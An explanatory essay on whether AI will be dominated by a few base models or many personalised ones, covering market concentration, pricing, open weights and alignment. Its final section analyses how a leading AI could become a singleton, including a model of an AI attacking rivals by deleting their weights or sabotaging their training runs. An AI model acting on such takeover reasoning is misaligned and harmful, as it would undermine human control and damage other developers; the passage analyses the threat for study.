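# Many personalised AI models or a few dominant ones, and what each would mean for alignment

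## What do "many personalised models" and "a few dominant models" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could develop in two broad ways. Nearly everyone might rely on a few very capable models, or there might be many models, each fitted to a particular person or organisation. The difference matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, because it affects whose intentions a system follows and how many separate systems have to follow them.

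Both pictures are already partly true. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom use its chatbot, ChatGPT. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for download. These figures are compatible because one counts users and the other counts published files. Someone who expects a few dominant models and someone who expects millions of personalised ones may therefore have the same world in mind but be counting different parts of it.

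### From training to use

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and the weights together determine what the model does with an input. Training adjusts the weights automatically, over a huge number of examples, to improve the outputs. For practical purposes the finished weights are the model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it.

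The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) breaks development into stages, sometimes carried out by different companies. Pre-training comes first and costs the most. Developers spend weeks or months feeding the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which many writers call a foundation model. The most capable base models at any given time are the frontier models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

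Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour and skills. Developers show it worked examples, or reward it for outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. When a customer does further training of this kind, it is usually called fine-tuning. A hospital group, for example, might fine-tune a general model on its own radiological images. Fine-tuning can be very cheap. One method, distillation, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have used it to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples.

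A company can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights. It can write instructions that the software puts before every request, such as "answer in Spanish" or "never discuss competitors". It can also add memory, which means the software stores facts from earlier conversations and includes the relevant ones in later requests. Two people who ask the same question of a model with the same weights can then get different answers. A base model changed in any of these ways is a variant, and a variant fitted to one person or organisation is a personalised model. The term covers everything from a saved note that a user is vegetarian to months of retraining on a bank's records.

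The last step is to build a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models (GPT-5 was one) with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. In an agent, the surrounding software also gives the model tools such as a web browser and a memory, and the model takes many actions in a row toward a goal, such as finding and buying a plane ticket. The company that trains and supplies a model is its provider, and the company that puts it to use, perhaps after changing it, is its deployer. OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of the models in ChatGPT.

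Providers also decide whether to let the weights out. With closed weights, customers send requests over the internet to a model that runs on machines under the provider's control. With open weights, anyone can download the file, run it and retrain it, and the provider cannot call the copies back. ("Open source" properly means more than this. It also covers things like the code, the training data and the documentation, and people still argue over which of them a developer must release.)

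A firm can therefore have its own model without possessing it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that used their own legal data and expertise to fine-tune OpenAI models on computing infrastructure that OpenAI also supplied. They sell the results to attorneys as online assistants for drafting documents and managing litigation.

### How many, at which layer?

Engineers and economists describe AI as a "stack" of layers, each supplying the one below it. Chip designers and manufacturers are at the top. Cloud companies rent out the chips in data centres, data firms collect and label training material, base-model providers use both to train models, and application builders turn the models into products for businesses and consumers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model providers and used an automated search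 of more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, including investors, universities and regulators. That count is uncertain. It falls to around 4,500 without the organisations that appear only once or twice, and the search is most complete for organisations connected to the big providers. The map is still useful for showing how often one organisation holds several roles. A cloud company may also train models and sell applications, so it is better to think of the layers as roles than as groups of companies.

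The answer to "how many?" differs at each layer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured several layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is easier to interpret.

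| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging (joining processors and memory) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

United States agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on this measure. Most of the public argument is about the layer that scores as the least concentrated of the five. But the measure counts suppliers, and a handful is still very few if the concern is how many organisations decide what a billion people's AI will and won't do.

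There are far more models further downstream, but the counts need careful reading. Laufer and colleagues traced families of models on Hugging Face from each base model to its descendants. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants across five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, only five were fine-tuned. The other thirteen were quantizations, compressed copies that need less memory to run and are listed separately but are hardly different models. Fine-tuned models with the same parent also resembled each other more, on average, than they resembled the parent, which suggests that developers who customise a model independently tend to change it in similar ways (towards English only, for example). This comparison relies on developers' descriptions of their models, such as licence, language and task, so it is weak evidence about how the models behave. People do use the variants.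 According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, models with continued pre-training for another 16%, and quantized models for 4%.

A provider runs many copies of the same model to serve many users at once, but the copies add no variety because they share the same weights. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds get to decide almost everything.

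So anyone who claims that "AI is concentrated" needs to specify which layer they mean. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, concludes that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist at every other layer. The existence of these alternatives doesn't show how many people use them.

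### Two imaginary worlds, counted

Suppose one company serves a billion people from one base model and keeps a separate memory for each of them. In another world, ten thousand organisations each train a model and hold the weights themselves. The first world has more models only if the base model combined with each person's memory counts as a separate model.

| | One base model, a billion memories | Ten thousand organisations with their own weights |
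|---|---|---|
| Base models | 1 | from 1 to 10,000 |
| Distinct sets of weights | 1 | 10,000 |
| Personalised models | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Owners of weights | 1 | 10,000 |
| Sets of values | 1 in the weights, with up to a billion sets of preferences on top | up to 10,000, with much overlap if the organisations share base models |

The single-company world has a hundred thousand times as many personalised models as the other world, but only one ten-thousandth as many owners. It is close to what OpenAI already runs, except that OpenAI has several models and, as CTV News reported in July 2026, more than two million business customers.

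The values row is hard to settle because a billion memories can hold a billion different sets of wishes, but the same weights interpret them all. The company can also impose shared limits, which are rules of behaviour that apply to every user whatever the personalisation. People disagree about how much real difference memory and instructions can make. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* argues that prompts change surface properties and leave a model's deeper habits in place. If each of the ten thousand organisations trained a frontier-class base model from scratch, even at $100 million each, the total cost would be $1 trillion, so nearly all of them would download one of a few open-weight models and retrain it. Their models would still inherit many of the same habits and blind spots, so owning separate weights doesn't rule out monoculture, the usual term for many decisions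 resting on the same or very similar models.

A mix of a few dominant models and many personalised ones is more likely than either alone. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, expects companies to keep training the core models centrally while the personal part moves onto people's phones and laptops, as stored personal data and small add-on sets of weights called adapters. There might then be five dominant base models and a billion personal adapters, each held by its user.

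### From a singleton to a very large population

Writers on the long-run future use other terms that describe power more than products. A singleton is a world in which one decision-maker, such as an AI, a government or a company, holds ultimate control. In their arguments, a singleton usually arises from a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all rivals combined.

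A world is multipolar when several or many AI systems of comparable power coexist. The term covers very different situations. Five powerful systems form an oligopoly, in which each can watch the other four, bargain with them, or join two of them against a third, much as great powers do. Game theory is the natural tool for analysing this case. With a billion systems, no single one matters much, and outcomes depend mostly on prices, laws and selection (which kinds of system get copied and which die out). Economics and the theory of evolution are better tools for that case.

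None of this determines how many different models there are at lower levels. A singleton could give every person on Earth a differently tuned assistant. If a billion assistants are built on three companies' base models, the base-model layer is still an oligopoly.

### Number, control and interests

How many models there are, who controls them and whose interests they serve are separate questions, though people often confuse them. An open-weight model is a single model, but everyone who runs it controls their own copy. When a provider hosts fine-tuned variants for thousands of customers, there are thousands of models, but one company can switch them all off.

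Control can be unclear even with a single model. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". In *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, an AI safety researcher wonders whether that country would be ruled by the company that owns the data centre or by the AI itself. We also can't tell who benefits just from knowing who rules. One company could train a single model to serve a billion users well, while ten thousand organisations could each train a model to get as much money as possible out of their customers.

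### Aligned with whom?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment in its glossary as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A claim that a model is aligned is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose intentions, values or norms are meant.

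Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct from social alignment, which is the most important distinction here. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. Social alignment takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. In one of their two examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and removes race from the data because he wants fair decisions. The program still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are biased. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program did not do what Ted wanted. In the other example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. It works, but political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark carries on. This is a failure of social rather than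 direct alignment, since the system did what Mark wanted.

Direct alignment can fail at three points. The operator has to work out the goal, convey it to the system, and get the system to turn it into the right actions. Personalisation mostly affects the first two, because a model with detailed information about a person has less to infer about their goals.

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and they note that these could be different parties. They usually are with personalised models, where the provider trains the base model, a deployer may adapt it, and somebody else uses it. So it is clearer to speak of user alignment, which is how well the system's goals match what its user wants, and societal alignment, which is how well they match what everyone affected wants. An agent that reserves tables at five restaurants because its user hasn't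 decided where to eat is well aligned with the user but badly aligned with the restaurants.

Thinking Machines wants many AIs that belong to the people they serve, though it builds tools for customising models and so has a commercial stake in the answer. Windows on Theory also argues for spreading power over AI widely, with no single party in charge. Others think AI is so dangerous that it would be safer with a government, a careful company or a well-aligned AI in control. The dispute is hard to settle because putting capable models into many hands weakens any would-be monopolist but also leaves nobody able to stop every misuse.

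## Does the economics of AI favour a few dominant models?

Training a frontier base model is very expensive, but running it one more time is cheap. Industries with costs like that, such as railways and electricity grids, tend to end up with few suppliers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, applied this reasoning to AI and asked whether the fierce competition between AI companies at the time could last. Their argument is about base models and applies much less strongly to the variants people make from them.

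### The cost of training, spread over customers

Korinek and Vipra separate three kinds of cost. Pre-training is a fixed cost, which means that the developer pays the same amount whether ten people use the model or a billion do. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power behind Gemini Ultra, which Google trained in 2023, and report that spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. Fine-tuning adds a much smaller fixed cost for each area of use. Finally, each request costs a little to answer. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of output from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to its own cost. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, roughly a syllable each, that models read and write. Companies bill by them.)

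A company with more customers can spread its fixed costs over more sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a competitive model costs $2 billion, customers buy 10 billion units of use in total, and each unit costs $0.10 to serve. If *n* firms split the market equally, each pays the full $2 billion but sells only 10 billion ÷ *n* units, so its average cost per unit is $0.10 + $0.20 × *n*.

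| Equal-sized firms | Total spent on training | Average cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $0.30 |
| 5 | $10 billion | $1.10 |
| 50 | $100 billion | $10.10 |

The same service costs more than thirty times as much with fifty firms as with one, even though all fifty are efficient, because customers pay for fifty training runs.

The formula also gives the number of firms that a market can support. If customers will pay no more than $1.10 a unit, at most five firms can cover their costs. If the market grew tenfold while the cost of training stayed the same, it could support fifty, but if both grew tenfold, it could still support only five. The outcome therefore depends on which grows faster. Korinek and Vipra thought this was unclear, but they saw rising training costs as a push towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two.

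Average cost rises much less when firms share a base model. If fifty firms use the same one and each spends $2 million on fine-tuning it, fixed costs come to $2.1 billion and the average unit costs $0.31, one cent more than under monopoly. With five hundred such firms, the average unit would cost $0.40. The costs that make fifty base models wasteful therefore do little to prevent hundreds of fine-tuned variants.

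Base models also have economies of scope, because one model can serve many markets. It can copy-edit, plan a holiday, find errors in code and answer health questions. A company that trained its model to sell to programmers can start selling to doctors for little more than the cost of fine-tuning. A newcomer that wants to sell only to doctors has to pay to train a base model or rent someone else's.

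Newcomers also face shortages of chips, text and skilled researchers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. High-quality public text is running out, and 79% of US news sites had blocked the software that OpenAI uses to collect text. This shortage favours companies that own search engines, email services or social networks. Developers can get round it by having models generate training data, but that takes more computing power, which is also scarce. Skilled researchers prefer employers who already have the chips.

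### From a few large firms to one or two

Economies of scale leave room for several large rivals. Korinek and Vipra describe how tipping and vertical integration could concentrate the market further.

A market tips when customers flow to one or two firms and the others give up. In many online platform markets, a first mover attracted many competitors, they all lost money for years, and the few survivors earned monopoly profits. Price competition makes such a shake-out likely in AI too. If the five firms in the example sell interchangeable models, each gains by undercutting the others until the price reaches $0.10, the cost of serving one more unit, and none of them recovers its $2 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 came close to it. Firms can't lose money indefinitely, so either some of them leave or they make their models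 different enough to charge more. Inflection AI more or less left in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence.

The economics of AI only partly resemble those of platforms. People joined social networks because their friends were there, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. Usage produces data that can improve a model, though this isn't the main source of quality. If the value of extra data falls quickly, a company that is behind may gain more from it than the leader does. Habit probably matters as much in AI as it did on the platforms. Unlike a platform, a lab with a better model can also use it to develop the next one faster.

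Vertical integration means one company owns several neighbouring layers of the stack. Google, for example, makes its own AI chips, trains the Gemini models and offers Gemini inside Gmail and Google Docs. An integrated company can deny its rivals chips or data, or offer its model to customers who never compare it with another. Customers may also gain from integration, because separate firms would each add a profit margin.

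Integration hasn't guaranteed success so far. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report from a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Google's share of enterprise API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year. (An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.) Labs that moved into applications did better. Annual spending on their coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion, about 70% of the market for AI coding tools.

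### Imitation, open weights and falling prices

AI labs have found it hard to keep a technical lead. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, sixteen labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so entry was still possible for someone with enough money.

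Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are only about 4.4 months behind the leading closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it has a reason to make the gap look small, but it also cites the research group Epoch AI, whose estimate is about four months. Mozilla's calculation is based on the length of task that a model can succeed at half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For closed models that length was doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. If the length doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long, so the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

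The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. In September 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as the best closed models on command-line tasks. But on expert-graded professional work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 points on the Elo rating scale, which means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Most of these scores come from the companies that sell the models.

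Open weights also reduce a developer's control over prices. A host that downloads the weights hasn't paid for the training, so in the worked example it can sell at just over $0.10, while a developer with a fifth of the market needs to charge $1.10. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. The number of companies hosting models there grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and fourteen open-weight models each had at least ten hosts. They found that open-weight models were almost 90% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores.

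But somebody still has to pay for the training. Meta could give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising, and Korinek and Vipra add that the first Llama was too far behind the frontier to compete in any other way. On OpenRouter, the number of developers offering closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number offering open ones reached 75, though some of these had only modified other people's models. This fits the cost argument quite well, since few newcomers tried to pay for training by selling exclusive access.

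Prices for a given level of ability have fallen steeply. Demirer and colleagues, who tracked the lowest price for input text at a given benchmark score, found that the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell about a thousandfold in two years. Mozilla, which used a blend of list prices, put the fall at about sixtyfold in 45 months. On either figure, a company that trained a model two years ago can't charge much for it now. Customers' bills don't necessarily fall, though. The average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant during 2025 because people kept moving to better models. Prices can also rise, as in August 2026, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek increased its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times.

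### Do customers switch?

Users appear to switch models often. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of the traffic, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI were each the leading developer for part of the year.

Much of this turnover takes place within a single company's range, though. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* concludes from this research that new models rarely take their demand from a rival's users. BigDATAwire reported that in an earlier Menlo survey, from mid-2025, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing, so at most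 about one in nine had switched supplier.

Demirer and colleagues also had records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Just over half of the firms there used only one model in a given month of mid-2025, and most of the others concentrated more than 90% of their usage on one model. The only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so this is weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks.

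More recent figures suggest faster movement. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, publishes an index of the AI traffic its corporate customers send through its systems. According to Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage of the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 7.2% to 38% of traffic to closed models in six weeks in autumn 2026. OpenAI had been gaining on Anthropic before that, so at least some of the movement was between companies. Over the same six weeks, Claude Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, fell from 5.5% to 0.6% despite scoring highest on Databricks' coding test. The likely reason is price, since Fable cost $7.47 per task and Opus $1.62.

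Customers also want different things from a model, which may do more than loyalty to keep several developers in business. In late 2025 programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average score of 0.51 on an index of benchmark results, while people translating text used models that averaged 0.32. The best available model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens went through models that scored about 0.6 or below. Most customers evidently didn't think the best model was worth its price for what they were doing.

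Markets for particular uses can be much more concentrated than the market as a whole. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, many uses scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about the score a market would get if two or three firms split it equally, and translation scored close to 8,000. The whole marketplace scored much lower because different developers led in different uses. Several large developers therefore don't guarantee that people doing a particular kind of work rely on several different models.

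These findings come from an unusual group of customers, since OpenRouter attracts young technology companies and programming made up nearly half of its recent use. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. Neither problem is likely to overturn the findings, because the turnover and the price gaps are so large.

### Why spending and usage give different pictures

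Menlo and Mozilla published their reports within about two months of each other in autumn 2026, and their findings seem to conflict. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of what enterprises spent on deploying AI, up from 50% a year earlier, while total spending grew from $33 billion to $177 billion. Anthropic had 55% of API spending and OpenAI 31%. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 very large companies for another venture-capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and also saw an "emerging oligopoly".

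Mozilla, by contrast, reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in August 2026 as the developer with the most requests on OpenRouter, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models with the most traffic that month had open weights. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, gives open models an even larger lead on OpenRouter. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens among Databricks' customers rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

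| What the figure measures | Share of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US enterprises' spending on models, September 2026 | 4% | Menlo Ventures |
| US enterprises' tokens, September 2026 | 19% | Menlo Ventures |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, December 2025 | about 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Tokens to models hosted by Databricks, November 2026 | 30.9% | Blake |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, later snapshot | 69.1% | Tunguz |

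Price explains almost all of the difference between Menlo's two figures. The Chinese journalist 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, cites average prices from Menlo's report of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If open models have 19% of the tokens at those prices, their share of spending should be (0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70), or 4.2%. Price has a similar effect in OpenRouter's 2025 data. Nagle, in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, reports that closed models had about 80% of usage on OpenRouter and 96% of revenue, at roughly six times the price of open models.

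Menlo and OpenRouter also cover different customers. Menlo's figures draw on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American enterprises, many of which probably buy directly from the labs. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts OpenRouter at just under 1% of the market for running language models, and developers who use a marketplace like that are the most inclined to shop around. Menlo's 69% also includes spending on finished products, such as the labs' own coding agents, which a count of tokens on OpenRouter leaves out.

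Menlo profits if Anthropic does well, and Mozilla wants open source to succeed, so each has a reason to favour its own conclusions. But each also reports facts that don't suit it. Menlo found that open models' share of usage had risen from 11% to 19% in a year. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models make it into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The two reports can both be right, because open models are used more but still earn a very small share of the money.

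Token counts show how much each model is used better than spending does, but they are a poor guide to how many people rely on it, since agents account for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. To judge who can afford to train the next generation of models, spending is more useful. A developer competing for 4% of the money will struggle to match the training budgets of three labs that share most of the rest, unless an investor, a government or another line of business pays for the training.

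Open weights haven't produced many successful base-model developers either. In Menlo's breakdown of spending on open models, Moonshot's Kimi has 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11%, Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. Those shares give a concentration index of 4,125. Menlo's API shares give almost the same result, at least 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067, which is equivalent to about two and a half equal-sized firms. (Akimitsu's figure for the use of frontier models, about 1,150, was far lower.) A company that switches from a closed model to an open one still picks from a few families of base models, most of them Chinese.

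### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the market's future structure as undecided and presents four scenarios based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz is a Mozilla fellow writing in a personal capacity, and his main concern is what Europe should do.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most, apart from chip and computing suppliers |
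|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application builders and firms with good distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with some room for application builders |
| Specialized Frontiers | No, in particular fields | Low | Firms with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier labs and large technology companies |

Generic AI resembles the market for medicines after their patents expire. Brent Crude AI is named after a grade of oil, which is much the same whoever sells it but takes enormous investment to extract. In Specialized Frontiers, general-purpose models are mostly interchangeable, and lasting advantages come from resources such as a manufacturer's production records. Big AI is the scenario Korinek and Vipra worried about, and Gahntz argues that it is the only one of the four that would justify the frontier labs'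 valuations. In every scenario, suppliers of chips and computing power do well, and there is a risk of excessive concentration at some layer.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits different scenarios for different kinds of work. Customers pay a large premium for the best coding agents, and only a few companies can afford to train the models behind them, which looks like Big AI. Simpler work such as translation is closer to Brent Crude AI, because many cheap models are good enough but training one from scratch still takes a lot of capital. A task can move from the expensive group to the cheap one within months as open models catch up, while new tasks keep appearing at the frontier.

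If larger training runs keep producing models that customers will pay extra for, and the cost of those runs grows faster than the market, fewer firms can survive and Big AI becomes more likely. Generic AI becomes more likely if training gets cheaper, or if models get good enough that most customers stop caring about further improvement.

Personalisation could weaken or strengthen the dominance of a few models. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records has less need of the best general model, which favours Specialized Frontiers. A person whose assistant has years of stored memories may find it hard to leave the company that holds them, even if a rival's model is just as good. In that case, personalisation would strengthen the position of the few companies that supply the base models. A lot would depend on whether users could transfer those memories to a rival.

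Governments can influence how concentrated the market becomes. Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for APIs so business customers can switch models more easily. Gahntz recommends requiring services to work with one another, reducing the cost of leaving a cloud provider, and using public purchasing to support alternatives, because he expects these measures to help in most or all of his scenarios.

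A government could also push the market toward a few dominant models by banning open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If a ban stopped new releases, existing copies would quickly fall behind. On Mozilla's figures, an open model frozen in September 2026 would be about 16 months behind after a year, and closed models would by then handle tasks roughly eight times as long.

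## Could one AI system gain a lasting lead over all the others?

AI companies have so far taken turns in the lead, but that would end if one system got too far ahead for the others to catch up. The best-known argument that this could happen is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system that is good enough at AI research can help design a better version of itself, which can then do the same, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If each round is quick, the first project to reach this point may be far ahead of everyone else before the second one gets there. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, and could become a singleton by sabotaging its rivals, buying them or persuading governments to ban them.

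Bostrom's argument that one AI system could gain a lasting lead depends on how quickly AI improves. He thought that if going from human-level ability to far beyond it took days or weeks, two projects would be unlikely to do it at the same time, but if it took decades, several probably would. He also had to explain why the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to rule the world. He answered that people are often unsure they would win, content with limited power and hard to organise, and that a superintelligent AI might have none of these restraints.

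### What a four-month lead is worth

How far a leading system gets depends on the size of its lead, how much each improvement helps with the next, how long each round of improvement takes, and how quickly extra ability turns into power over rivals.

Early versions of the argument assumed that an AI would think at the speed of a computer chip, so a round of improvement could take hours or even seconds. Today's models produce a few thousand tokens a second at most, and training a successor takes roughly three to six months. A project four months ahead would therefore finish about one round before its rival reached the same starting point. Improvements to the software around a model can come faster, because nobody has to retrain the weights, but it's unclear how much they can achieve.

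Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *T* months, so that after *t* months it is C × 2^(t/T), where C is the starting level. A rival on the same path, *L* months behind, has C × 2^((t−L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

ratio = 2^(L/T)

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimate of *T*. Like Mozilla, it measures the length of the tasks a model can handle in skilled human time, and it calls this the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. With a lead of four months, roughly the gap between open-weight and closed models, the ratio of the leader's time horizon to the follower's is then 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2. If the leader can handle tasks of 27 hours, the follower can handle tasks of about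 12.5 hours. If the doubling time were one month, the same lead would give a ratio of 2⁴ = 16.

The formula no longer contains the time *t*, so the ratio is the same after ten years as after one. When both systems grow exponentially at the same steady rate, the leader's relative lead stays constant. For the ratio to increase, the growth rate has to rise with capability, or something has to slow the follower down.

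The table shows this with invented numbers. In every column, the rival follows the same path four months behind, and the first doubling takes 3.6 months. In the middle column, every doubling takes that long. In the other columns, each doubling takes either 25% longer or 20% less time than the one before.

| Months since the start | Ratio if doublings get slower | Ratio if doublings stay the same | Ratio if doublings get faster |
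|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 30 |

The three cases look nearly identical after four months and very different after sixteen. The growth in the last column can't continue for long, because its doublings would become infinitely fast at month 18. Something would run out first, such as chips or electricity, which take months or years to add. There is some reason to expect the first column instead, because each equal improvement in a base model's predictions has required multiplying the resources used to train it. Recent steady progress has relied on rapidly growing spending.

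A leader whose time horizon is 2.2 times the follower's isn't necessarily 2.2 times as powerful. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not how many times better. Time horizons help because they have a natural unit, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while one kind of error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error like that would probably shift the leader's and follower's horizons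 in the same direction, so the ratio between them is more reliable than either horizon.

### From capability to control

A leader also has to use its advantage before it disappears. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between attack and defence. The first AI needs a certain time to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable its rivals. The second AI starts later, by the length of the lag, and then needs time to prepare a defence. The result is a single winner if

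attack time < lag + defence time

The model leaves out the time an AI takes to become capable of attacking or defending, on the assumption that it is the same for both. Lag always favours the attacker. If attack and defence each take two months and the rival is four months behind, the leader has six months to complete a two-month attack before the rival's defence is ready.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assign probabilities to the lag, the attack time and the defence time. With an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 3 days, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, a single winner is nearly certain. The same numbers in any other unit of time give the same results. So a lag of a few months could be harmless or decisive, depending on how long an attack takes.

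Some routes to power look too slow for an AI with a lead of only a few months. Elections are held every few years, and earning enough money to buy up the world's AI chips would probably take too long as well. A cyberattack is more worrying. An AI that got into a rival's computers could delete the rival's model weights, or plant small errors that quietly spoil its next training run. Labs' own systems can be breached. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of a breach of its research infrastructure in July 2026, which happened while the company was testing its agents' hacking skills.

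Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage may depend on how hard both sides search for flaws in the defender's software. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that if each side finds only one flaw, they will probably find different ones and the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws is much safer. A wealthy lab with a model only slightly worse than the leader's might therefore withstand attacks that would defeat a poorer lab.

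The model assumes that the leading AI knows it is first and wants to disable everyone else. A company that sells AI services may have no such plan and might not attack even if its AI systems could. So the inequality is best read as a test of whether a takeover is possible.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

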